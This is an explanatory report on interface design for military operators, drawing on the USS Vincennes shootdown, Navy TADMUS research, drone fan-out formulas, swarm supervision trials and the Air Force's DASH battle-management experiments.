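A tablet makes the pilot look down. TWZ's *Here’s How Fighter Pilots Could Control “Loyal Wingmen” Via A Tablet* describes one that sits on the pilot's thigh. At 450 knots, an aircraft travels about 700 meters during a three-second glance.

In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 drone on a mock mission over Nevada, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. The flight demonstrated the connection between the two aircraft, but not how much attention the pilot had to give the tablet. Michael Atwood, an executive at the drone's maker, General Atomics, had flown with a tablet himself and found it "really hard to fly the airplane" while thinking about a drone. Lockheed Martin, however, reported that a tablet was workable for directing several drones at once in its own tests, according to TWZ's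 *F-35 AI-Enabled Drone Controller Capability Successfully Demonstrated*. Both could be right if Lockheed's drones needed fewer instructions. A buyer should ask how long the pilots looked down at the tablet and how this affected their flying.

In an Army simulator study, *AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment* (Durbin and Hicks, 2009), ten Apache pilots controlled a drone through the helicopter's built-in displays. The Army required a workload rating no higher than 6 on a standard ten-point scale and preferred 5 or less. The pilots' ratings met the preferred limit. They said the drone added to their overall workload, but that its camera made targets easier to find and engage. An F-22 pilot flies alone, whereas one Apache crew member can look down while the other flies.

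A screen can also reduce the need to look down. *Tactical Airspace Integration System Situation Awareness Integration Into the Cockpit* (Jessee and Morris, 2013) tested an electronic map with four experienced helicopter pilots. When a controller radioed changes to restricted airspace, the copilot had to write down coordinates and find them on the map. When the changes appeared on the map automatically, the copilot's overall and visual workload fell. The crews flew the same route each time, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The automatic updates also replaced a slow, awkward task, whereas directing a drone adds to a fighter pilot's tasks.

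### Matching each control to its task

A designer can choose different devices for different actions. In the following procedure, which draws on the FAA's guidance, the designer considers the actions one at a time.

1. List every action, including those that change a mode or hand control to someone else.
2. Write down what would happen if the user did it by mistake and didn't notice.
3. Decide how the user will know that the input registered and what the machine then did.
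4. Choose the control, with more protection and more obvious feedback where a mistake would be worse. A flip cover or a recessed button can help. The FAA doesn't recommend relying on a double-click or a long press.
5. Try it with gloves, vibration and interruptions.

Suppose two soldiers share a bomb-disposal robot, and the same thumbsticks drive it and move its arm.

| Action | Consequence of a mistake | Feedback needed | Suitable control |
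|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | The robot hits the bomb | Live video, and an immediate stop on release | Thumbstick |
| Switch the sticks between driving and the arm | The operator tries to extend the arm, and the robot lurches forward | The active mode in large text over the video, and a switch position the hand can feel | Two-position switch |
| Open the gripper | The robot drops the bomb | Gripper position on the screen | Recessed button, away from the camera controls |
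| Hand over control | Both soldiers think the other is driving | The name of the person in control, prominent on both screens | A button on each handset, with the robot stopped until both soldiers press |
| Change the map view | Almost none | The new view | Touchscreen |

If the robot also carries a weapon, firing it needs a separate approval as well as a guarded switch.

The thumbstick suits this robot because the robot should stop when the soldier lets go. It would be a poor throttle for a destroyer, which has to hold its speed after the sailor lets go. The handover of control between soldiers should be tested hardest. An examiner should interrupt it halfway, as the report of lost steering interrupted the handover on the McCain, and ask each soldier which of them is driving before either touches a stick.

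## Laying out the display for fast decisions

A crew with good controls can still misread the situation and act on the mistake. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing about 290 people. The plane was an Airbus climbing on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and the ship's computers were recording the climb, but the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward them.

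### What the Vincennes crew could see

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers, weapons and displays. The captain and his senior officers sat facing four large screens, each 42 inches square. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), these screens showed each track as a symbol with a line for its course and speed. An operator could attach a label of up to 24 characters, but the screens couldn't show a track's current altitude. To get that, someone had to select the track at a console and read a number off a text panel. To learn whether the aircraft was climbing, they had to remember the number and compare it with a later reading.

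The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Crews had standing guidance to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the flight had a hostile-sounding label before anyone knew anything else about it.

About three minutes later, an operator checking transponder signals saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner's symbol, but his equipment kept monitoring the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The inquiry concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Another operator then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen, which now showed a definite aircraft type but no altitude. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain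 raised his hand in acknowledgment, but nobody else questioned the identification.

The ship's tapes reveal how far some of the crew's recollections differed from the data.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude a crew member later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

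The altitudes that reached the captain were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then, 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, an operator began reporting a descent. The inquiry couldn't establish why he reported it. He may have called out distances that listeners took for altitudes, or he may have confused the distance and altitude on his panel. The two were easy to confuse because the aircraft was at 12,370 feet when it was 12 nautical miles away, so a falling distance in miles could be mistaken for a falling altitude in thousands of feet.

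Navy medical specialists suggested a psychological cause, "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The captain's main air-defense adviser could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he trusted the operator and passed the report on.

Track numbers may have added to the confusion. The airliner's number changed from 4474 to 4131, and a British warship then briefly used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. The inquiry found that the ships' computers hadn't confused the two tracks, but the tapes show that one operator called up the old number for five seconds. Two of the Vincennes crew later recalled the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots. It never went much above 385, but the distant aircraft was flying at 448, which may be a coincidence.

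Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought that the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. That is true if the captain already believed the aircraft was an F-14, but seeing it climb might also have weakened that belief. The chairman still recommended that the Navy look at showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. He also wanted the vital data in one place, so the captain wouldn't have to look back and forth between displays.

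### How experienced officers recognize a threat

The Navy responded with a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, trace it to the Vincennes disaster and the attack on USS Stark a year earlier, in 1987. The Stark's captain held fire on an approaching Iraqi aircraft that he didn't consider a threat, and it attacked his ship and killed members of his crew. A display that only made captains more cautious about firing would therefore have prevented the Vincennes disaster but made an attack like the one on the Stark more likely.

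The program's researchers studied how officers in a warship's combat center work out what is going on. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that 87% of the information exchanges in this task involved comparing what the officers were seeing with patterns they knew from experience. In another 12%, the officers put together a story to explain facts that fitted no familiar pattern. In 94% of their choices about what to do, they picked a known tactic that suited the rules of engagement. They seldom listed options and weighed them, which is what textbook decision theory recommends.

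Matching is fast, but it depends on which features an officer can see. Hutchins and her co-authors count about twelve that help identify an aircraft and its intent, few of which mean much alone. An aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally not a threat, and one below 10,000 feet is more likely to be. Many aircraft fly between those heights, where an officer can learn more from whether the aircraft is climbing or descending than from its altitude. The Iranian airliner was in this range for roughly its last two minutes.

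The researchers also tested experienced teams on the Navy's existing displays. Officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and held on to their first judgment of a track after new information contradicted it. The crew of the Vincennes made similar errors. Because experienced teams made them even in a simulator, without the danger of combat, it is hard to attribute the disaster to one unusually careless crew.

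### The Navy's prototype

The TADMUS team built a prototype that put on screen much of what officers had been trying to keep in their heads. It took the same data that the ship already had and drew more of it as pictures. Its main parts were:

- *Track history.* A graph plots an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship, with its path so far and the reach of both sides' weapons. On the Vincennes, it would have shown a line that rose all the way.
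- *Altitude arrow.* An arrow beside the altitude shows whether the aircraft is climbing, level or descending, so nobody has to compare two readings.
- *Response timeline.* Bars mark the earliest and latest distance at which each planned action is useful, such as issuing a warning. A pointer moves along the scale as the aircraft approaches, and color shows which actions the crew has already taken. In early tests, most recorded errors were actions that officers had failed to take.
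- *Evidence for and against.* A panel lists what supports the current judgment, what contradicts it and what the officer must assume in order to accept it. For the "F-14", the military code would have gone on one side and the steady climb on the other.

In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain why the prototype mostly avoided telling officers what to do. They distinguish a command display, which gives an instruction such as "engage", from a status display, which gives the facts behind it. An officer who gets only the instruction has to spend time working out the reasons before acting on it. The response timeline partly combines the two, naming an action and showing that the aircraft is close enough for it to work.

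The layout also grouped information by how quickly an officer had to decide. The summary, track history and timeline filled the top half of the screen, where an officer with only seconds could read them. The evidence panel sat below, for decisions that allowed more time.

### Eight teams, with and without it

Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight expert Navy teams, focusing on each team's captain and tactical action officer, who work together on these decisions. Each team ran four simulated peacekeeping scenarios full of ambiguous tracks, two with only its usual displays and two with the prototype added. This let the researchers compare each team with itself, so a few strong teams couldn't skew the results. They also varied the order of the scenarios and displays so that practice wouldn't favor either condition.

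During each scenario, the researchers asked the team which tracks mattered most, then compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the prototype named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through. Late in the scenario the difference disappeared, perhaps because the threats had become obvious by then. Teams with the prototype also took significantly more defensive actions in time against imminent threats and spent less of their radio talk passing basic sensor data.

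The prototype had no link to the map, and the teams still asked one another where a track was as often as before. The officers found the text-heavy parts harder to use, especially a list of alerts.

The experiment has three limitations that matter to a buyer. First, the teams used the prototype in addition to their old displays, so the gain may have come partly from having another screen. Second, the researchers couldn't measure each part separately, so nobody knows how much the altitude arrow or the evidence panel contributed. Third, the version they tested differed slightly from the one the paper describes. It lacked the built-in map and had a panel of colored squares comparing each track with known threats, which the officers disliked and the designers later dropped.

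The results also bear more on the Stark than on the Vincennes, because the Stark needed to act sooner against a real threat. The paper doesn't report how many neutral aircraft teams attacked by mistake. The officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding such attacks, but those ratings are opinions and don't measure what the officers did with the panel.

### RAPTOR and the risk of adding more

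An Army prototype called RAPTOR applied similar thinking to ground combat. It had separate displays for friendly resources, enemy resources, the ratio between the two forces and the timing of the plan. Its designers wanted a commander to see these relationships directly instead of working them out from reports.

*Raptor* (Hall, 2009) compared the RAPTOR interface with an experimental version of an existing Army interface, which put much of the same information in menus and written reports. Participants followed a simulated attack and a simulated raid, reported on both sides' forces, and rated their own workload. They performed significantly better with RAPTOR in six of seven statistical comparisons. The thesis also reproduces aids that participants improvised while using the Army interface, which suggests that it left them with a lot to keep track of.

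Unlike the Navy teams, Hall's participants each used only one interface, so differences between the people who used each one could have affected the scores. Hall's adviser had also co-written an earlier paper on RAPTOR. Hall's result agrees with the Navy's, but an independent test in which each person used both interfaces would be more convincing.

Neither experiment shows that putting more on the screen helps. *Decisions, decisions… and even more decisions* describes a live field trial of a digital system for land warfare. Flaws in the system made decisions harder, slower and more prone to error, and some gave users extra decisions to make. The successful prototypes spared users something specific they would otherwise have had to remember or calculate. Designers should probably leave out a new panel if they can't say what it would spare users from remembering or calculating.

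### Icons, minimaps, color and alerts

Several game conventions do the same job as the TADMUS modules. Many strategy games show a timer on each ability so the player knows when it will be ready, much like the Navy's response timeline. A row of unit portraits at the bottom of a game screen lets a player monitor several units at once. The later TADMUS prototype had a similar row of buttons, with the highest-priority track on the left. When priorities changed, the buttons moved, which drew the officer's attention away from whatever he or she had been looking at.

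The ordinary game icon is more dangerous because it doesn't show how certain the identification is. A game's computer created every tank on the map, so a tank icon is always right. On a military map, a person or software has judged that the object is a tank, and the same icon can stand for a confirmed sighting or a guess. The "F-14" tag on the Vincennes had this flaw. The ship's radar operators couldn't even tell how large the aircraft was. A dashed outline for a suspected type and a solid one for a confirmed type would show the difference without taking up more space.

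A minimap, the small map of the whole battlefield in the corner of a game screen, helps a player who has zoomed in on one fight notice another. The Vincennes had something like it, because its large screens could cover different distances at the same time. The crew noticed the airliner within seconds of takeoff but misjudged it. A minimap shows each track as a dot, without its altitude or any sign of uncertainty, so it should lead users to a fuller view, and they should never approve an attack from the minimap itself.

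Color speeds up searching as long as the designer doesn't use it for everything. The TADMUS map had a faded background, and its symbols differed in shape as well as color, which also helps users who can't tell red from green. If a color scheme has only "ours" and "theirs", users have to put every doubtful track into one or the other. The Ukrainian drone video avoids this by using orange frames for soldiers who might be from either side.

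Icons should also show how old their information is. A vehicle that a drone saw an hour ago shouldn't look like one that it can see now. The later TADMUS prototype showed each alert's age instead of its clock time, because officers wanted to know the age and would otherwise have had to work it out.

Alerts work best when they point to the thing that needs attention. As the Vincennes prepared to fire, an officer pressed "engage" four times, and each time the system displayed "select weapon". The officer pressed the missile button only after the captain had turned the firing key. A game would usually gray out "engage" and highlight the missile button. That would have saved the officer some seconds, but also sped up an attack on an airliner. It makes more sense to begin with alerts that help a crew judge a track, such as one that appears when an aircraft labeled as diving is climbing.

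### Doubt in view or one step away

*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) tested two ways to show uncertainty on the map of the Team Awareness Kit. Recognition software had identified possible targets, and the map showed how likely each identification was to be correct. In one design, a label beside the target always showed the probabilities. In the other, the target had a dot, and the user had to hover over it to see the details.

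The researchers built the scenario in OneSAF, the Army's simulator, and paused it at decision points to check what users understood. Users had the highest situation awareness with the always-visible labels. These labels also ensured that users read all the probabilities, whereas users can miss information that appears only when they hover over a dot.

The study had a small sample and compared only two designs, and unlike a real battle, its scenario did not change while users answered questions. On a crowded map, permanent labels would overlap and could hide the tracks. A sensible compromise is to keep the full label on any track that is waiting for a decision and shorten the rest. Hovering is a poor choice for this software because many people run it on touchscreen phones, where they can't hover.

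### One vehicle shown in two ways

Suppose recognition software finds a long vehicle under some trees. In tests under similar conditions, 60 of every 100 vehicles that looked like this were enemy missile launchers, 30 were civilian trucks and 10 were friendly trucks. The map could show the vehicle in either of these ways.

| | Game-style icon | Icon with visible doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | Solid red launcher | Dashed yellow vehicle |
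| Label | "Launcher" | "Launcher 60%, civilian 30%, friendly 10%" |
| Age | Appears after a tap | "Seen 4 min ago" |
| Evidence | Appears after a tap | For: length. Against: no escort. Unknown: what is under the canvas |

An operator who took the red icon as fact and attacked 100 such vehicles would hit 40 wrong targets, 10 of them friendly. The second display shows that risk and identifies the canvas as the feature to check.

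So the operator sends a drone for a closer look, and the camera shows what seems to be an ordinary cargo bed. If 80 of every 100 trucks look like this, and 20 of every 100 launchers do too because crews disguise them, then 12 launchers, 24 civilian trucks and 8 friendly trucks remain from the original 100 vehicles. The chance that this one is a launcher has fallen to 12 in 44, or about 27%.

If the first display always shows the most likely type, its red launcher symbol now changes to a civilian truck. An operator who glances at it will think the danger has gone, although the chance that the vehicle is a launcher is still more than one in four. The second display changes to "Launcher 27%, civilian 55%, friendly 18%", with a downward arrow beside the first figure. The operator can see that the evidence for an attack is weakening and that friendly troops should still keep their distance.

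The percentages can be trusted only as far as the tests behind them. If the developers tested the software only in open desert and the vehicle is in a forest, "60%" may be as misleading as the solid red icon, and more persuasive because it looks like a measurement. Until someone has tested the software in forests, the label should read "vehicle, type unknown".

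## Setting how many machines one person directs

The operator in the last example had one drone to send for a closer look. Someone directing ten drones has to notice which one needs help, work out what it is doing and give it an order before the next one needs attention. Each military drone needed at least one operator when Gacy (2011) reviewed video games for the U.S. Air Force in *Capability and Interface Assessment of Gaming Technologies*. Some needed several, and the work was so demanding that shifts often lasted only two or three hours. The Air Force wanted one person to control several drones.

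### Why drone software looks like a strategy game

People who played strategy games were already directing dozens of units that moved and fought largely by themselves. Three of the controls they used suit drones especially well:

- *Group selection.* The player selects several units, often by drawing a box around them, and gives them all the same order.
- *Waypoints.* The player clicks a point on the map, and the unit travels there without steering.
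- *Queued orders.* The player sets several points or tasks in a row, and the unit works through them.

*Development of a Swarm UAV Simulator Integrating Realistic Motion Control Models* (Jiang, Jose and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulator that copied the conventions of StarCraft II. In five-minute trials, fifteen students used up to four drones to search a damaged city for people and vehicles. The most basic version let them fly only one drone at a time by hand. Another let them send one or more drones to a single waypoint, and the most advanced let them queue waypoints. Students found both waypoint versions significantly less frustrating than flying by hand. They also found them less mentally demanding, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

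The researchers reported no difference between a single waypoint and a queue, but five minutes may be too short for a queue to save much work. They also wanted to know whether experience with strategy games helped, but published no result on that.

Game interfaces have faults that matter more with real machines. In the original StarCraft, a unit acknowledges an order aloud, but the game gives no notice when the unit finishes or gets stuck behind an obstacle, so the player has to notice on the minimap that it has stopped moving. The spoken reply also identifies only the type of unit, so it wouldn't alert someone directing ten identical drones that they had selected the wrong one. Gacy suggests that game designers leave out such notices on purpose, because a player who only responded to prompts would feel less involved, but a drone operator needs them.

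### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can direct before some are left waiting. It depends on how long a machine works acceptably alone (neglect time) and how long the operator takes to give it one instruction (interaction time).

**Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

Suppose a drone can search alone for 120 seconds and each instruction takes 20 seconds. While the first drone is searching, the operator has time to instruct six others, for a total of seven drones.

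If the operator also has to wait 20 seconds for each drone's video to load before giving the instruction, each interaction takes 40 seconds. The fan-out is then 120 ÷ 40 + 1, or 4, which is three fewer drones than without the wait.

By the same formula, better controls could let one person direct more drones. With the original figures, halving the interaction time to 10 seconds raises the fan-out from 7 to 13, and so does doubling the neglect time to 240 seconds. Group selection reduces the interaction time per drone because one instruction serves several drones. Queued orders lengthen the neglect time.

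*FleetScape* (2026), which tested a mixed-reality map for supervising drones, used measured times to choose its fleet sizes. In pilot studies, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Taking manual control, for example after a collision warning, occupied the operator for about 38 seconds, including five seconds to grasp the situation. If every interaction took that long, one person could manage about seven drones. The researchers chose fleets of 5, 10 and 15. Their formula omits the "plus one" but gives the same answer if the interval is measured from the start of one interaction to the start of the next. In the first example above, that is 140 ÷ 20, or 7.

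No single number of machines suits every task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an early study in which Olson and Wood found diminishing returns beyond about eight simulated robots. They suspected that this limit depended heavily on the task, and the later work found some tasks where returns did not level off.

### What the formula leaves out

In the first example, an operator with seven drones is busy for all 140 seconds of every cycle. The operator can keep up only if the drones need help one at a time and at regular intervals.

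If a gust of wind stops all seven drones at once and each can hover safely for only a minute, the operator reaches the fourth just in time but is too late for the other three. A fleet that often faces shared emergencies should therefore have no more than four drones per operator, unless the drones can land or return by themselves.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated from tests of a single robot that supervising ten robots would occupy one person 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The paper warns that these averages do not show the maximum number of simultaneous alerts or the longest waiting time. For example, an operator who is idle for most of an hour can still face three emergencies in the same minute.

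The operator also needs time to understand the situation again after switching between machines. The five seconds in *FleetScape* may be enough for a familiar problem, but someone who has been steering one drone through a building may need much longer to remember what the others were doing. Gacy saw this risk in Raven Squad, a game that lets the player switch between an overhead map and one soldier's view. Players felt more in control in the soldier's view, but an operator who stays in the equivalent drone view has less control of the others.

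Sudden changes in fleet size can also reduce accuracy and raise workload. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its color. Accuracy differed little when the number of drones changed by two from one clip to the next, but it fell when the number jumped by eight or more. After a small decrease, people tended to report more workload than when the swarm had been that size all along.

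The viewers only watched the drones, and real software could flag a missing one. Still, the result is a reason to transfer drones between operators a few at a time and not to assume that someone who has just given up two drones is ready for a new task.

### The Subterranean Challenge interface

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge was a competition in which robots searched tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces for objects. Only one person on each team could supervise its robots. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes the interface that a team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used in the final. The interface drew on the video games StarCraft, Age of Empires and Command & Conquer.

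The main screen showed each robot's condition beside its pending tasks and a three-dimensional map. If a robot fell over or ran low on battery, its status flashed red, and the supervisor could click to go straight to it. To send a robot somewhere, the supervisor could click the destination and then choose any robot from a menu, even one off the screen.

An automated assistant called Copilot scheduled the roughly 60 tasks needed to prepare and launch a team of four robots. The first version saved the supervisor from memorizing the tasks but added work, because the supervisor had to start most of them, do parts by hand and confirm that each was finished. The developers then automated more of the tasks.

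In an earlier round, without Copilot or the new interface, the team took more than five and a half minutes on average to send each robot into the course. In one run at the final, it sent in six robots in 5 minutes 31 seconds. The team had changed both the interface and the automation, so the improvement may have come more from Copilot than from the game-style screen. The researchers didn't measure the supervisor's workload.

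The team also wanted the supervisor to review each report of a possible object in 15 seconds instead of about 90, so it added keyboard shortcuts and let the supervisor correct an object's location by dragging it on the map. The team could then have the software report less certain detections, and the supervisor checked nearly six times as many reports in the same time. This made the search more thorough but left the supervisor no time to direct more robots.

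The team normally used four to six robots in the competition, although it had tested up to 11. Kaufmann and colleagues say that the supervisor could have handled more than six, but the robots' data might then have overloaded the radio links.

### How often the software should propose a new plan

Software that assigns drones to tasks can recalculate the plan whenever something changes. Each new plan may be slightly better than the last, but the operator has to read it.

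Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of human-automation consensus in multiple unmanned vehicle scheduling*, tested three rates of replanning in a simulation where people supervised a network of different types of unmanned vehicles. Rapid replanning could cause high workload and worsen the whole system's performance. Some operators ignored the software's prompts to consider a new plan and replanned rapidly on their own, which increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. People with video-game experience tended to cooperate more with the software and performed better, though cooperating helps only when the software's plans are good.

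If reviewing a plan takes 15 seconds, reviews take up an eighth of the operator's time when a new plan arrives every two minutes, and half when one arrives every 30 seconds. In the second case, the operator who could direct seven drones in the first example can direct only three, because reviews leave just 70 seconds of each 140-second cycle for giving instructions.

In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere, Clare and Cummings (2010) recommended letting operators adjust how often the software generates plans for approval. The earlier experiment suggests that this freedom should be limited, because some operators replanned too often when they had the choice. A designer could set a minimum interval between plans and let the software break it only for an urgent change, such as the loss of a drone.

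### One commander and a hundred vehicles

In November 2021, teams in DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) program tested swarms of small drones and ground robots in an Army training town at Fort Campbell. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured the workload of one team's two commanders, who normally took turns directing the swarm alone.

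The commander worked in a virtual-reality headset, looking down on a three-dimensional model of the town. Most orders were ready-made tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building. The software could choose suitable vehicles, plan their routes and replace drones that were low on battery. Adams, in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, compares the commander to a quarterback who chooses a play and adjusts it to the weather and the defense. Workload rose while the commander prepared an order and dropped once it went out.

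Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Software used these readings to estimate the commander's overall workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. About 3% of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) were in the overload range. The longest continuous period of overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds.

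That spell occurred because the communications network kept failing while the commander was trying to issue orders to just 30 simulated vehicles through a malfunctioning system. Later in the same shift, the commander directed more than 100 simulated vehicles, and the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range. The longest overload of the previous day came while the same commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active and which drones needed new batteries.

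The other commander reported feeling "red lined" when the software couldn't be trusted to choose vehicles. During shifts that mixed real and simulated drones, the commander sometimes had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew. At another point, the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute old.

Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100. The trials support that for a well-prepared expert, but they have several limitations:

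- *The people.* Both commanders had helped develop the system and used the interface for several hours a week.
- *The count.* In one two-hour shift, a commander deployed 103 different vehicles, but some were simulated and they weren't all active at once.
- *The workload estimate.* The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single drone. A noise meter also failed repeatedly, and stress probably inflated the estimates of physical effort.
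- *The task.* The vehicles recognized printed tags that stood for enemies, civilians and bombs. Doubtful identifications would have given the commander more to judge.
- *The helpers.* Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and looked after the hardware.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a second OFFSET team that also tested one operator with more than 150 vehicles. These numbers are far above the seven in the worked example because the OFFSET commanders directed groups and left most details to software. When that software failed, they had to deal with vehicles one by one, and the ordinary fan-out limit applied again.

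### Orders in plain language

Several recent systems let the operator type or speak an order such as "avoid the northwest quadrant", which a language model turns into instructions for the drones. This could reduce interaction time, especially for missions that would otherwise need many clicks or lines of code.

*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) tested, on people, a system that combines a language model with formal rules about the order and timing of tasks. Non-experts took 48 seconds to plan a mission with it, compared with 101 seconds by hand. The average number of interactions with the swarm fell from 3.49 to 0.79, and participants rated their workload 49% lower. In another comparison, heart-rate and skin measurements suggested that mental workload fell by only 11.5%.

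*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) reported that its system, which takes instructions in plain language, completed 94% of missions in an average of 463 seconds. Operators who wrote the instructions as code completed 87% and took 1,295 seconds. Two other approaches in the same test were faster, at about 390 seconds, but completed only 11% and 62% of missions. Writing code by hand is slow, so the result doesn't show how much time plain language would save an operator who already has a good map with waypoints.

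Other work has focused on whether the software can carry out the order. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) tested six language models on four simulated swarm missions and found that specialized planning tools and runtime guardrails made the models substantially more robust. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) ran 255 simulated missions with one to five drones and derived a simple rule for predicting how long a mission will take. An operator could use that rule to decide how many drones to send, but the researchers did not test it with people and present the benefits for operators as hypotheses.

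A short order can be ambiguous. "Avoid the northwest quadrant" might refer to the town or to the whole search area, and it might or might not apply to drones already there. So the software should draw the forbidden area and the new routes on the map before any drone moves. The interaction time must then include the seconds the operator spends checking the map.

### Signs that an operator has too many machines

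In the OFFSET trials, commanders often rated their workload lower than sensors measured it, so asking operators whether they are coping isn't enough. It is better to add machines a few at a time in a simulator and measure what happens to the mission and to the machines that need help.

The table shows invented results for an operator whose drones can hover safely for 60 seconds while they wait. In each trial, the examiner causes ten stalls, some at the same time, and a drone can stall more than once.

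| Drones | Areas searched in an hour | Longest wait for help | Stalls noticed within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 25 seconds | 10 of 10 |
| 6 | 29 | 50 seconds | 9 of 10 |
| 8 | 33 | 95 seconds | 7 of 10 |
| 10 | 31 | 170 seconds | 4 of 10 |

The operator searches the most areas with eight drones, but at least one drone then waits longer than it safely can, so the limit here is six. With ten drones, the total search area also shrinks, which is the clearest sign of overload but the last to appear.

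The examiner should also pause the simulation and ask where a particular drone is, what it is doing and how much battery it has left. Wrong answers show that the operator has lost track, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Other warning signs are sending orders to the wrong drone, spending long periods on one drone while others wait, and approving new plans without opening them.

Performance may collapse suddenly as one person directs more machines. Gacy points to Missile Command and Tetris, in which a skilled player can survive many levels and then lose almost everything on the next, because each mistake makes another more likely. The same can happen with drones if a stalled one blocks the others' path. An operator who barely copes with eight drones may therefore fail badly with nine, so the working limit should be comfortably below the point of collapse.

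The trial should last as long as a real shift. *From One to Many* (2024) found that people rated a task as harder when more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions. The trial should also include a failing radio link and use ordinary operators instead of the system's developers. If an operator can manage six drones when the automation works but only two when it fails, the other four must be able to land or return without help.

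## Setting the pace of decisions

An operator with six drones still has to decide how to respond to what the drones find. Software can now propose responses faster than anyone can read them. As with Delta, whether this helps depends on whether it saves time on gathering information or on checking it.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

In 2025 the U.S. Air Force held three two-week trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) in Las Vegas. Software developers built tools alongside air battle managers, who direct aircraft in combat, and the managers then tried the tools in simulated battles.

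The tools in the April trial helped crews work out which actions were possible and permissible when they found something, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Crews worked through one scenario unaided, then a similar one with the software. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the average decision time fell sevenfold and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions. The software's error rate was about the same as people's. Because the crews always used the tools second, practice may account for some of the speed gain.

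DASH 2, in July, was about choosing the best available weapon for a target. The software made recommendations in under ten seconds, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A commander who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes for one problem and almost 17 hours for all 20. In practice, the commander would look at a few options near the top of the list and miss a good one ranked 200th, so the extra options are useful only if the ranking is good.

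The software in DASH 2 was about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. In one case, a single flaw in an algorithm made at least a fifth of the recommendations invalid, and fixing it would have raised the valid share from 70% to more than 90%. A software flaw can repeat the same mistake across thousands of options before anyone notices, while a tired person's mistakes are scattered.

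In DASH 3 in September, people and software planned whole courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the software produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met that standard.

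This compares the best software with typical human work. Seven teams built software for the trial, and a buyer would also want to know how the average and worst systems did. The article, from an Air Force public affairs office, doesn't include those results, the number of plans or how they were judged. It would also help to know why more than half of the professionals' plans failed. If the crews faced unfamiliar problems or lacked their usual staff, the software's lead might be smaller in a real headquarters.

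The machine's time also excludes the time people need to read the plan. Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant who took part, said that some of the plans were "about 80% solutions" and gave her a good foundation to build on. If a crew needs five minutes to check and repair a one-minute plan, the total is six minutes. That is still about three times as fast as 19 minutes, but much less than the 19-fold gain implied by the headline figures.

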